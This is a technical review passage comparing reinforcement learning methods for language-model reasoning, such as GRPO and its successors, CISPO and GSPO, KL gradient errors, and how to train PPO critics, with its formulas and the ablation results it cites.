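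Later papers agree on the direction of the effect but not on how much it matters. *R²PO* (2026) reports that after 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers to school mathematics problems grew from an average of 281 tokens to 295, while correct ones stayed at 212. The change is small and was measured on only 100 questions. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) finds that training on wrong answers contributes significantly to longer output. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeats its comparison of training on correct and wrong responses, this time using the unbiased version of GRPO, and finds the same performance trends.

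*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that GRPO's division by response length made training unstable for Qwen3-1.7B-Base but not for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The base model's responses to the same prompt varied much more in length, so the weights $1/|y_i|$ did too. A team that starts from a base model therefore has more reason to remove the length division than one that starts from a trained reasoning model.

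### What is left is RLOO

Without the two divisions, the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean. As the account of RLOO showed, this is RLOO's advantage times a constant, $(G-1)/G$, which is 15/16 with 16 responses per prompt. Liu and colleagues note the equivalence themselves. (One formula in their appendix still divides by the standard deviation, evidently by mistake.)

Dr. GRPO keeps PPO's clip but leaves out the KL penalty. The clip has no effect when each batch is used for only one gradient step, so in that case Dr. GRPO is RLOO without a KL penalty.

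### Groups with identical rewards

With a success rate $p$ and $G$ independent responses, all the rewards in a group are equal, and so all its advantages are zero, with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

At a success rate of 10% and $G = 8$, that is $0.9^8$, or 43% of groups. At a success rate of 1% it is 92%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the Big-Math success rates:

| Responses per prompt | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
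|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with identical rewards | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

Drawing groups directly from the 64 recorded attempts gave nearly the same figures for groups of up to 16. Increasing the group size helps less and less, because Llama-3.1-8B failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded in all 64 on another 7.2%.

When every response in a group gets the same reward, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. RLOO and Dr. GRPO do the same, because they also compare responses within a group. These zeros are correct on average, so they don't bias the update, but they make it noisier by leaving fewer useful responses in each batch. The noise gets worse as the policy learns to answer more of its prompts correctly every time.

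*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, repairs this with dynamic sampling. It discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples new prompts until mixed groups fill the batch.

Dynamic sampling requires the trainer to generate extra responses. On Big-Math with eight responses per prompt, it would have to generate about 1.8 groups for each one it kept. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, where the policy came to solve most problems every time, the figure was 3.5. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also warns about this extra generation. Yu and colleagues argue that it needn't slow training much, because if the trainer already waits for the longest responses in each batch, GPUs that finish early can generate the extra groups. Their run with dynamic sampling reached the same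 accuracy sooner than the run without it.

### Does filtering introduce a new bias?

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization*, object that discarding prompts or responses biases the gradient by changing the distribution the policy learns from. This is true of some methods, but the objection is weak when applied to DAPO's filter.

Suppose a prompt comes up with probability $P(x)$, its group is mixed with probability $m(x)$, and its average update over all groups is $g(x)$. Groups with identical rewards add zero to that average, so the average over mixed groups alone is $g(x)/m(x)$. After filtering, the prompt makes up a share $P(x)\,m(x)/M$ of the batch, where $M$ is the overall proportion of mixed groups. Its contribution to the batch's average update is therefore

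$$\frac{P(x)\,m(x)}{M} \cdot \frac{g(x)}{m(x)} = \frac{P(x)\,g(x)}{M}$$

The factor $m(x)$ cancels, and $M$ is the same for every prompt. Filtering makes the average update longer but doesn't change its direction. (This assumes that there is no KL term, as in DAPO. A KL term would give even a group with identical rewards something to contribute.)

Bias arises if the trainer skips prompts it guesses will be uninformative before generating any responses, or discards responses whose advantages are small but not zero. Zhu and colleagues do both to save time, and correct for the bias with weights. For example, a prompt that the trainer skips half the time counts double when it is kept. With Qwen3-4B on MATH, they report training 2.37 times as fast as ordinary GRPO and average accuracy 3.36% higher across six benchmarks. Training is faster because the trainer generates and trains on less text.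 The accuracy gain is harder to explain, because the weights are supposed to keep the expected update the same.

### DAPO's ablation

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics and added their changes to GRPO one at a time. The scores are for AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts at each question.

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore responses that hit the length limit | 36 |
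| + raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + penalise overlong responses gradually | 41 |
| + average over all tokens in the group | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling (the full DAPO) | 50 |

Two of the changes deal with responses that the trainer cuts off at the length limit. Treating these as wrong can penalize sound reasoning that was cut short. The final version instead subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480.

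One repair averages the loss over all the tokens in a group, instead of first averaging within each response as GRPO does. Every token in the group then has the same weight, which removes the length bias within a group. Some bias remains between prompts, because the loss for a prompt with long responses is divided by a larger number of tokens. The change added only one point of accuracy, but Yu and colleagues say it made training more stable and kept response length from growing unhealthily. This fits the results with Dr. GRPO, which also changed length more than accuracy.

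Dynamic sampling added eight points, the most of any change. But the ablation is cumulative, so it doesn't show what dynamic sampling would have added to plain GRPO. AIME also has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points and gains of one to three points could be chance.

The starting score of 30 is also somewhat suspect, because DeepSeek had reached 47 by training the same base model with its own reinforcement learning recipe. Much of DAPO's 20-point improvement may therefore come from recovering details that DeepSeek had not published. DAPO still scored three points higher than DeepSeek's model, with half as many training steps.

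DAPO keeps the division by the standard deviation, so its success is no evidence for removing it.

### Clipping and rare tokens

The clip limits the relative increase in a token's probability, which restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with probability 0.01 stops contributing once it reaches 0.012. A token with probability 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so the clip never limits its increase. Yu and colleagues found that the tokens at the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. They also saw the policy's responses quickly lose variety, until those in some groups were nearly identical.

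DAPO raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. Reducing the lower limit as well would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero and reduce variety again.

This repair was too weak for MiniMax, a Chinese developer that trained its M1 model with 16 gradient steps on each batch of responses. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) traces poor results with GRPO to words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning. The base model rarely wrote these words. After the first gradient step, their probability ratios often exceeded the limit, so they contributed nothing to the remaining 15 steps.

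MiniMax's method, clipped importance sampling policy optimisation (CISPO), limits the weight of such a token instead of dropping it. Each token's gradient is

$$\min(\rho_{i,t},\, 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\; \hat{A}_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

The trainer treats the weight in front as a constant when it differentiates. Suppose the probability of "Wait" has risen from 1% to 3% in a successful response, so its ratio is 3. GRPO and DAPO would leave that token out of the gradient for the rest of the batch. CISPO with a cap of 2 would keep raising its probability, using a weight of 2. Lambert describes this as accepting some bias to reduce variance, because the capped weight is no longer correct but no single token can dominate the update. Unlike the clip, CISPO never stops updating a token because its probability has already moved a long way.

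MiniMax compared the methods on Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO's training data. CISPO scored higher on AIME 2024 than GRPO and DAPO after the same number of steps, and it matched DAPO's score in half the steps. CISPO borrows dynamic sampling and a length penalty from DAPO, so comparing it with DAPO tests the capped weights better than comparing it with GRPO. The advantage should shrink when a team makes fewer updates per batch, and disappear if it makes only one.

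Other developers have loosened the clip in different ways. One method, covered in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, replaces the sharp cut-off with a gradual one. In their 2026 language-model runs, Wei and colleagues ignored a token only if its ratio was below 0.5 or above 5.

### One ratio for the whole response

Probability ratios cause more trouble in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks ("experts") and send each token through only a few of them. A small change to the weights can send a token to different experts and change its probability sharply. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) reports that after a single gradient update to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, about 10% of the experts that processed the same response were different. These changes made token ratios fluctuate so much that GRPO training failed to converge.

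Zheng and colleagues had previously dealt with this by recording which experts each token used during generation and forcing the same choice during training. This works, but it takes extra memory and communication. Their new method, GSPO, instead uses one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

$$s_i(\theta) = \left( \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)} \right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

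*Rethinking GSPO* (2025) explains that this is more stable because a few extreme ratios hardly move an average over thousands of tokens, even if one token in ten has switched experts.

GSPO clips $s_i$ at 0.9997 and 1.0004, and a response outside these limits contributes nothing. A 1,000-token response reaches the upper limit when the whole response has become about 1.5 times as probable, and a 10,000-token response reaches it at about 55 times.

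In Zheng and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3-30B-A3B, GSPO scored higher than GRPO in mathematics and programming with the same training computation, although GRPO had the help of the recorded experts. GSPO did so while discarding about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GRPO's token-level gradients are too noisy to be of much use.

The theoretical argument in "Group Sequence Policy Optimization" is less convincing. It is that a probability ratio can correct for an outdated policy only when averaged over many samples, whereas GRPO has one sampled token at each position. But the correction is right on average even with one sample, and a batch contains many responses. A better objection is that each of GRPO's ratios corrects only for its own token and ignores changes in the probability of the rest of the response. GSPO's geometric mean of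 the token ratios isn't an exact correction either, since the exact correction is their full product.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tests the ratio on the same kind of model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Training with GSPO's clip but without the ratio as a weight gives learning curves that mostly overlap with GSPO's. This is expected with limits like Zheng and colleagues', because a response inside them has a weight within 0.04% of 1. The benefit evidently comes from dropping responses that have drifted too far.

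*HISPO* (2026) and *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) criticise GSPO for treating every token of a long response alike. The latter adds that tight clipping can slow learning. The first criticism seems overstated, since GRPO also gives every token of a response the same advantage. A token's ratio measures how much its probability has changed, not how much the token contributed to the reward.

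Some unstable ratios have a simpler cause, numerical error. MiniMax found that its generation and training software gave noticeably different probabilities for the same tokens, which kept the reward from rising. Computing the model's output layer in 32 bits instead of 16 brought the probabilities into close agreement, and the reward began to rise. A team should rule out such errors before changing its algorithm.

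### Errors in the KL gradient

GRPO's KL term estimates the divergence correctly but has the wrong gradient, as shown earlier. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) explains why such mistakes are common. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own samples, so changing the weights changes both each sample's log-ratio and how often that sample appears. When a program differentiates an estimate made from fixed samples, it captures only the change in the log-ratios.

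For a single token, with $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, three popular estimates behave as follows.

| Term in the loss | Average value | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| $-\log u$ | The KL divergence | Zero |
| $u - \log u - 1$, as in GRPO | The KL divergence | That of the divergence in the opposite direction |
| $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2$ | Only roughly the KL divergence | That of the KL divergence |

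The plain estimate in the top row adds only noise to the update. In Tang and Munos's small numerical experiments, minimising it increased the divergence. Of the three estimates, only the squared one has the right gradient, although it is also the only one that is biased as a measure of the divergence.

GRPO's version of the penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, but it leads to a different optimum. Suppose two one-token responses have rewards of 1 and 0, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and $\beta = 0.1$. The best policy gives the worse response a probability of 0.005% under the intended penalty and 4.8% under the penalty that GRPO's gradient follows.

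Penalizing each token separately causes another error in responses with many tokens, because it leaves out each token's effect on which tokens come after it, and so on how far they will diverge from the reference model. The correct gradient multiplies $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ by the sum of the log-ratios from token $t$ to the end of the response.

One repair is to move the KL penalty back into the reward, as in PPO and RLOO, so that each token's update also accounts for divergence at later tokens. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) also credits each token with later divergence, in a method that keeps token-level ratios but drops PPO's clip.

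Tang and Munos found that using the correct gradient made a significant difference for language models when the policy was far from the reference model, as in distillation, where a model learns to imitate a different one. The incorrect gradient matters little when the policy stays close to the reference model.

Many developers avoid the question by dropping the KL term, as DAPO, Dr. GRPO and CISPO do. Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty exists to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, which is unnecessary with a rule that checks answers because the rule is equally accurate everywhere. Yu and colleagues add that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. Dropping the term also removes the reference model from memory. These reasons apply to verifiable rewards. When the reward model is learned, the policy can still exploit the reward model's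 errors, so the penalty and its gradient still matter.

### Comparing the repaired methods

The successors to GRPO overlap a good deal, but they disagree about which parts to repair.

| Method | Divides by the group's standard deviation | Averages over | Tokens or responses outside the clipping range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Each response | Drops the token |
| Dr. GRPO | No | A constant length | Drops the token |
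| DAPO | Yes | All tokens in the group | Drops the token, with a higher upper limit |
| GSPO | Yes | Each response | Drops the whole response |
| CISPO | Yes | All tokens in the group | Keeps the token with a capped weight |

GSPO keeps both divisions that Liu and colleagues removed, yet it outperformed GRPO in Alibaba's tests. Therefore, neither division makes training fail, at least in a large model that has already learned to write long reasoning.

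The few independent comparisons from 2026 disagree. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) chose CISPO because a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues had found that it reached the highest performance in long runs among the algorithms of the preceding year. MiniMax itself kept an adapted version of CISPO for its next generation of models, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reports the opposite order for open-ended tasks. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, Qwen3-8B scored 45.2 when trained with DAPO, 44.3 with GSPO and 42.4 with CISPO. On LLMEval, the scores were 51.3, 50.2 and 49.3 respectively. These runs served as baselines for a new method, so their settings may not have suited each algorithm equally well. Qwen3-8B also has no experts to switch between, which removes GSPO's main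 advantage.

Removing the length division has the clearest support of any repair in 2026, particularly for base models whose responses vary widely in length. It mainly makes training more stable and wrong answers shorter. There is a sound argument for removing the standard deviation when rewards are graded, but for right-or-wrong rewards the 2026 evidence comes from a simulation in which dividing by the standard deviation helped on the hardest problems. The choice between GSPO and CISPO matters mostly to teams that take many gradient steps per batch or train mixture-of-experts models.

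## Why is a critic hard to train, and what does a good one add?

RLOO, GRPO and the successors to GRPO described above give every token of a response the same advantage, so one mistake in a long solution also counts against the correct steps. With a critic, different steps can get different advantages, but this helps only if the critic's predictions are accurate, and in PPO they often aren't. The critic has only one outcome per response to learn from, it may start as a copy of a reward model built for a different task, and common settings train it mostly on its own earlier predictions. Since 2025 researchers have fixed many of these faults, and PPO with a repaired critic has matched or beaten GRPO in several mathematics experiments.

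### A ten-step solution with one mistake

Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time. In one attempt it finds a good method at step 3, which raises its chance of success to 80%, and then makes a sign error at step 7, which lowers it to 5%. The answer is wrong, so the reward is 0. The last three columns give each step's advantage.

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | GRPO | Perfect critic, λ = 0 | Perfect critic, λ = 1 |
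|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2: restate the problem | 50% | −1 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 3: find a good method | 80% | −1 | +0.30 | −0.50 |
| 4–6: apply it correctly | 80% | −1 | 0 | −0.80 |
| 7: make a sign error | 5% | −1 | −0.75 | −0.80 |
| 8–9: continue from the wrong value | 5% | −1 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 10: state a wrong answer | 0% | −1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

(GRPO's figure assumes that half the group succeeded. Without the division by the standard deviation it would be −0.5.)

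GRPO discourages all ten steps equally, including the discovery at step 3. With a perfect critic and λ = 0, PPO reinforces step 3, discourages step 7 and leaves the others almost unchanged.

GRPO gives step 3 the right advantage on average. Of the responses that find this method, 80% succeed and get an advantage of +1, while 20% fail and get −1, so the average is +0.6. A good critic therefore reduces noise, which lets the policy learn the same thing from fewer responses. This should matter more in long responses, where one outcome determines the advantage of thousands of tokens.

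Even a perfect critic helps much less at λ = 1. Step 3 now gets −0.50, because its advantage includes the later failure. The critic still removes most of the penalty from steps 8 to 10, which came after the solution was lost. PPO can reward a good step in a failed response only at lower values of λ, where an inaccurate critic also does the most harm.

### Replacing the critic with more samples

One way to get accurate values is to estimate them by sampling instead of training a critic. A language model can restart from any partial response, so *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) samples nine continuations from the policy at the end of each reasoning step and averages their rewards. Every token in a step gets the same advantage, which is the average after the step minus the average before it. The policy doesn't train on these extra continuations.

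One of their examples gives $f(x) = 2x - 3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5 - 4x$, and asks for $g(4)$. A correct solution finds the $x$ for which $f(x) = 4$. The policy instead set out to find $f(4)$, and that step got an advantage of −0.6, while every other step got 0. (The last step contains a second mistake, since $g(5)$ is −11, not −15, but the solution had already failed by then.) Most steps in their sample hardly changed the chance of success, so giving every token the same advantage is usually wrong for most of the response.

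The VinePPO experiments used DeepSeekMath 7B and the smaller RhoMath 1.1B, trained on MATH and GSM8K with 512 responses per batch and at most 1,024 tokens per response. VinePPO was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models on both datasets, and its lead was larger on MATH, the harder dataset. With the 7B model, each VinePPO training step took 583 seconds, against 312 for PPO, but VinePPO needed 2.8 times fewer steps to match PPO's best accuracy, so it took about two thirds of the time. With the smaller model, the paper reports that VinePPO was three times as fast as PPO to reach that accuracy, but the paper's average step times imply that it was closer to twice as fast.

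The PPO baseline was strong because Kazemnejad and colleagues had searched over its batch size, λ, KL coefficient and several other settings. They reused those settings for GRPO and RLOO and retuned only the KL coefficient, so these two baselines were reasonable but less well tuned.

VinePPO's values are more accurate than PPO's, and it also uses them differently. The search had chosen λ = 1 for PPO, so PPO subtracted a prediction from the final reward, while VinePPO took differences between neighbouring values, as PPO would at λ = 0. VinePPO's gain probably comes from combining these differences with more accurate values, since differences between inaccurate values would be mostly noise.

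### What do PPO's critics get wrong?

Kazemnejad and colleagues also measured how accurate PPO's critic was. As the true value of each partial response, they took the average reward of 256 continuations. The critic's predictions were seldom within 0.05 of this value early in training, and the share that were rose to only 65%. VinePPO's nine-sample estimates managed 70–90%. (Most of those successes were probably at points where the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. An average of nine zeros and ones can be 0.44 or 0.56 but nothing in between, so it always misses a true value of 0.5 by more than 0.05.)

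In a second test, the critic had to pick the best of five possible next steps from the same point. For most of training, it did little better than chance. Its errors also grew towards the end of a response, while VinePPO's shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that early steps resemble the critic's training data, so it can rely on memorisation there but not later in the response.

Yet this critic scored well on the usual measure, explained variance, which is the share of the variation in true values that a critic's predictions account for. Its explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9. The two results are compatible because a critic can explain most of the variation by separating easy problems from hard ones, whereas choosing between next steps for the same problem means distinguishing values that may differ by only a few hundredths. Such a critic is useful as a baseline but poor at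 identifying which step went wrong.

### Few outcomes and uneven noise

For a batch of 512 responses with 1,000 tokens each, the critic makes 512,000 predictions, but the batch contains only 512 outcomes. If the critic trains on the observed rewards, every token of a correct solution gets a target of 1, including the tokens of a bad step that the policy later recovered from. The critic has to learn from many different responses which kinds of text tend to lead to success.

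The targets are also much noisier at some points than at others. A reward of 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.25 where the policy succeeds half the time, but only about 0.01 where it succeeds 99% of the time. *EasyPPO* (2026) finds that this noise can largely determine the size of the critic's gradients. To correct for this, it rescales the critic's errors according to the noise, limits the size of the critic's gradients and trains the critic on somewhat smaller minibatches.

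The same paper traces some instability to responses that run past the length limit. A trainer can ignore these responses instead of treating them as wrong, as in DAPO's first repair. But suppose the policy finishes only half its responses to a problem, and 80% of those are correct. A critic trained only on finished responses will predict 0.8, although the policy's average reward is 0.4 if unfinished responses get 0. *EasyPPO* leaves overlong responses out of the policy's update but keeps them in the critic's training. It reports more stable training and better performance in programming, mathematics and multi-turn search.

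### Starting from a reward model

Many teams, including InstructGPT's developers, start the critic as a copy of the reward model, although a reward model is trained to score only finished responses. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that reward models tend to give lower scores to less complete text. A critic copied from one therefore predicts higher scores as the response goes on, even if the response isn't getting better.

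PPO treats each rise in the critic's prediction as a sign that things are going better than expected. If the prediction rises by 0.001 per token and λ is 0.95, GAE adds up the later rises and gives early tokens a false advantage of about 0.001 / (1 − 0.95) = 0.02. Tokens near the end have fewer rises ahead of them, so their false advantage is smaller. Yuan and colleagues found this bias towards early tokens when they plotted advantages against position. They blame it for a collapse in which a model that had learned to reason at length gave much shorter responses as soon as training began, and its accuracy fell.

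### The fading reward

At λ = 0.95, the weight of the final reward in a token's advantage halves about every 13.5 tokens. After 1,000 tokens it is

$$0.95^{1000} \approx 5 \times 10^{-23}$$

The critic's training has the same problem if its target is the GAE advantage plus its old prediction. For a token far from the end, that target consists almost entirely of the critic's own predictions for the next few dozen tokens. Information about the reward therefore moves back only a short distance in each round of training, while the policy keeps changing.

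This fault is easy to miss. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a critic on such targets with λ = 0.99. Its explained variance soon approached 1, but the policy's training remained unstable. The critic was predicting targets built from its own earlier predictions, which is much easier than predicting rewards. When they used the observed rewards as targets instead, explained variance became meaningful again and training was more stable.

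### Repairing PPO for long reasoning

Yuan and colleagues proposed VC-PPO, a version of PPO with two fixes. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the critic on responses from the frozen starting policy, so that it no longer behaved like a reward model. During reinforcement learning, they used λ = 1 for the critic's targets but kept a lower λ for the policy's advantages.

The VC-PPO experiments used Qwen2.5-32B, trained on mathematics and tested on recent AIME questions. These runs allowed about 8,000 tokens of context. Every version of VC-PPO in the table used λ = 1 for its critic.

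| Method | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO with λ = 0.95, no repairs | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 1 | 29.4% |

With λ = 1, the policy did worse than with GRPO, and bootstrapping slightly from the critic added 12.5 points. Ahmadian and colleagues had found that bootstrapping hurt PPO on dialogue, and Kazemnejad and colleagues had found the same on mathematics. The results probably differ because Yuan and colleagues had pretrained their critic, so bootstrapping did less harm. Their responses were also much longer, so there was more noise to remove. The amount of pretraining mattered too. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150.

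With twice the context, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. This ten-point gap probably overstates VC-PPO's advantage. Yuan and colleagues don't describe how they tuned GRPO, and DeepSeek had already reached 47% from the same base model with its own recipe and different training data.

A simpler fix is to use λ = 1 for both the critic and the policy. Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open project that trains base models to reason, did this in 2025 with otherwise plain PPO and no KL penalty. Its training was stable, but Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) judge in *VAPO* that its results were only comparable to those of GRPO and DAPO.

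DeepSeek's comparison fits this pattern. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on MATH with PPO and GRPO. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 but came close to it at λ = 1. GRPO was DeepSeek's method, so it was presumably well tuned. Guo and colleagues concluded that PPO could compete after careful tuning but wasn't worth the extra resources. They didn't test PPO with a pretrained critic and separate values of λ, the setup that Yuan and colleagues found outperformed GRPO.

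### VAPO against DAPO

VAPO, also from ByteDance, keeps both of VC-PPO's repairs and adjusts the policy's λ to the length of the response:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha |y|}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, λ is 0.98 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. Whatever the response's length, the weight of the final reward halves with every 3.5% or so of the response, counting back from the end. At the first token the weight is roughly $e^{-1/\alpha}$, or about two billionths, so the advantages of early tokens depend almost entirely on the critic. In a long response, though, each advantage takes in more of the later tokens than it would with a fixed λ of 0.95.

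Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on batches of 8,192 responses, 16 for each of 512 prompts. VAPO scored 60 on AIME 2024, against 50 for DAPO, and three separate runs all peaked at 60 or 61. Yue and colleagues then removed one component of VAPO at a time.

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ for critic and policy | 33 |
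| VAPO without length-adjusted λ | 45 |
| VAPO without the higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO without averaging over all tokens | 53 |
| VAPO without extra imitation of correct responses | 54 |
| VAPO with one response per prompt | 55 |
| VAPO | 60 |

VAPO performs worse than DAPO if any one of its three critic repairs is removed. This helps explain why so many teams had given up on critics, since a team that adopted only one or two of the repairs would have concluded that DAPO was better.

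DAPO is a stronger baseline than Yuan and colleagues' GRPO because it is a carefully tuned recipe for the same base model, though its score comes from the original DAPO paper rather than a new run. The critic doesn't account for all of VAPO's ten-point lead. Unlike DAPO, VAPO also trains the policy to imitate its own correct responses, and without this its lead is four points, or about one of the 30 AIME questions. The critic's contribution could be larger than four points, because VAPO doesn't use dynamic sampling, the change that added the most to DAPO's score.

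### Can a small critic guide a large policy?

Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, tested how small a critic can be. A critic with 0.6 billion parameters helped train an 8-billion-parameter policy, but less well than a critic the same size as the policy. A critic with 1.7 billion parameters could guide the 8-billion-parameter policy but not a 14-billion-parameter one, which needed a critic with 4 billion.

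Their method, AsyPPO, averages the predictions of two small critics. At first this helped little, because both critics started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data, so they made nearly the same predictions. The team then split the responses to each prompt between the critics, so that both trained on every prompt but on different responses. After this change, averaging helped, and two critics of 1.7 billion parameters could guide the 14-billion-parameter policy. Larger critics did better, but more than two added little.

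AsyPPO's main test used Qwen3-14B-Base, with 1,024 responses per batch and four passes over each batch. With two 4-billion-parameter critics, AsyPPO scored about three points higher than GRPO on average across four mathematics benchmarks. The team took its GRPO settings from an earlier study of reinforcement learning recipes, so the baseline was sensible, but they don't report tuning it for this task.

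The three points are weak evidence that the critics' predictions help, because AsyPPO also uses the two critics in other ways. It excludes the 20% of tokens on which the critics agree most from the policy's update, on the theory that the policy has little left to learn from them. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter policy, this masking alone added about six points. AsyPPO also rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, except at the tokens on which the critics disagree most. GRPO had neither feature. The experiment does show that a critic can be much smaller than the policy.

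### Bounded predictions and raw advantages

Qi and colleagues used a simple test to look for further causes of instability. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 problems it could already solve, with 1,024 responses per batch. Any sound method should reach a nearly perfect reward on such a small set, so a failure suggests a fault in the training itself.

PPO's reward rose at first and then collapsed, even at λ = 1. The cause was PPO's clip rather than the critic. The clip restricts rare tokens much more than common ones, and limiting each token's absolute change in probability instead of its relative change made training stable. But training became unstable again at λ = 0.99, where the critic's errors enter the policy's update.

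One of those errors was surprisingly basic. All rewards were 0 or 1, but the critic's output could be any number, and it often predicted values outside that range. Qi and colleagues fixed this by passing the raw output $z$ through a curve that stays between 0 and 1:

$$V = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(z)$$

They also stopped normalising advantages. Many PPO implementations subtract the batch's mean advantage from each advantage, then divide by the standard deviation. Once the policy solves nearly every problem, the true advantages are close to zero, so the estimates are mostly noise, which the division amplifies. Without the division, updates shrink as the policy improves. Removing the normalisation reduced overfitting on this small dataset but helped only modestly in a larger run.

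The full recipe, BPCO, adds length-adjusted λ and needs only one response per prompt. Qi and colleagues compared it with Dr. GRPO, which used 16 responses per prompt, and gave every method the same total number of responses. BPCO did better than Dr. GRPO when training the 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 problems. On two 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models, it did better with Qwen3-30B-A3B and about equally well with the base version. On open-ended prompts that a judge model scored against a rubric, BPCO learned faster, but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up.

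This comparison is fairer than most, because all the methods used the same rule for updating the policy and differed mainly in how they estimated advantages. Qi and colleagues don't report tuning Dr. GRPO separately, though. BPCO also trained on 16 times as many different prompts per batch, which may account for some of its lead. However, Yue and colleagues found that VAPO did better with fewer prompts and more responses to each, scoring five points higher with 16 responses to each of 512 prompts than with one response to each of 8,192.

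Their older critic baseline stopped improving within 100 steps on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even though it used λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a length-adjusted λ for the policy. Those fixes had worked for VAPO but were evidently not enough here.

### Giving the critic the answer

The policy has to solve problems without the reference answer, but developers can show it to the critic, which is used only during training. This doesn't bias the baseline, because the answer is fixed before the policy starts writing. The answer helps because a real critic may not be able to solve the problem, and comparing a solution with a known answer is much easier. A perfect critic wouldn't need it, since the problem determines the answer.

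Qi and colleagues found that, on the larger mathematics dataset, giving the critic the reference answer sped up training, helped the critic explain more of the variation in rewards, and raised accuracy on AIME 2025. Official solutions also helped a little, even though only 7,300 of the 40,300 problems had one. On the smaller set of 1,460 problems, accuracy rose faster but began to fall sooner, a sign of overfitting. In the open-ended task, giving the critic the judge's rubric improved its predictions but not the policy.

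Wei and colleagues also found that better predictions by the critic made little difference to the policy's accuracy in mathematics. At the last token of a response, a critic with access to privileged information explained 97% of the variance in rewards, compared with 53% for a critic that read only what the policy read. But the best accuracies of the policies trained with these two critics differed by at most 0.9 points at every batch size from 16 to 4,096.

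The better critic probably made so little difference because its predictions improved on the other's mainly late in a response. The two were almost equally accurate near the start, and the gap widened towards the end. By then the policy has usually written its answer and the trainer is about to observe the real reward, so an accurate prediction adds little information. Recognising a mistake at step seven of ten would add a lot.

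The choice of λ may also explain why Qi and colleagues saw more benefit. Wei and colleagues used the same length-adjusted formula with $\alpha = 1.5$, which gives the final reward about 51% of its full weight at the first token. In Qi and colleagues' small test, the best $\alpha$ was 0.4, which gives it about 8%. When the final reward has less weight, the policy depends more on the critic's predictions and can gain more from better ones.

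## When does a critic repay its cost?

A critic is worth using if training it takes less compute than generating the extra responses the policy would need without it. RLOO and GRPO don't have to store or train a critic, but they have to sample several responses to each prompt. Their updates can also be noisier, so they may need more responses in total to make the same progress.

Suppose generating a response costs $a$ and training the policy on it costs $u$. A critic of the policy's size adds about another $u$. If GRPO needs $k$ times as many responses as PPO to reach the same result, PPO is cheaper when

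$$k(a+u) > a+2u, \qquad \text{or} \qquad k > 1 + \frac{u}{a+u}$$

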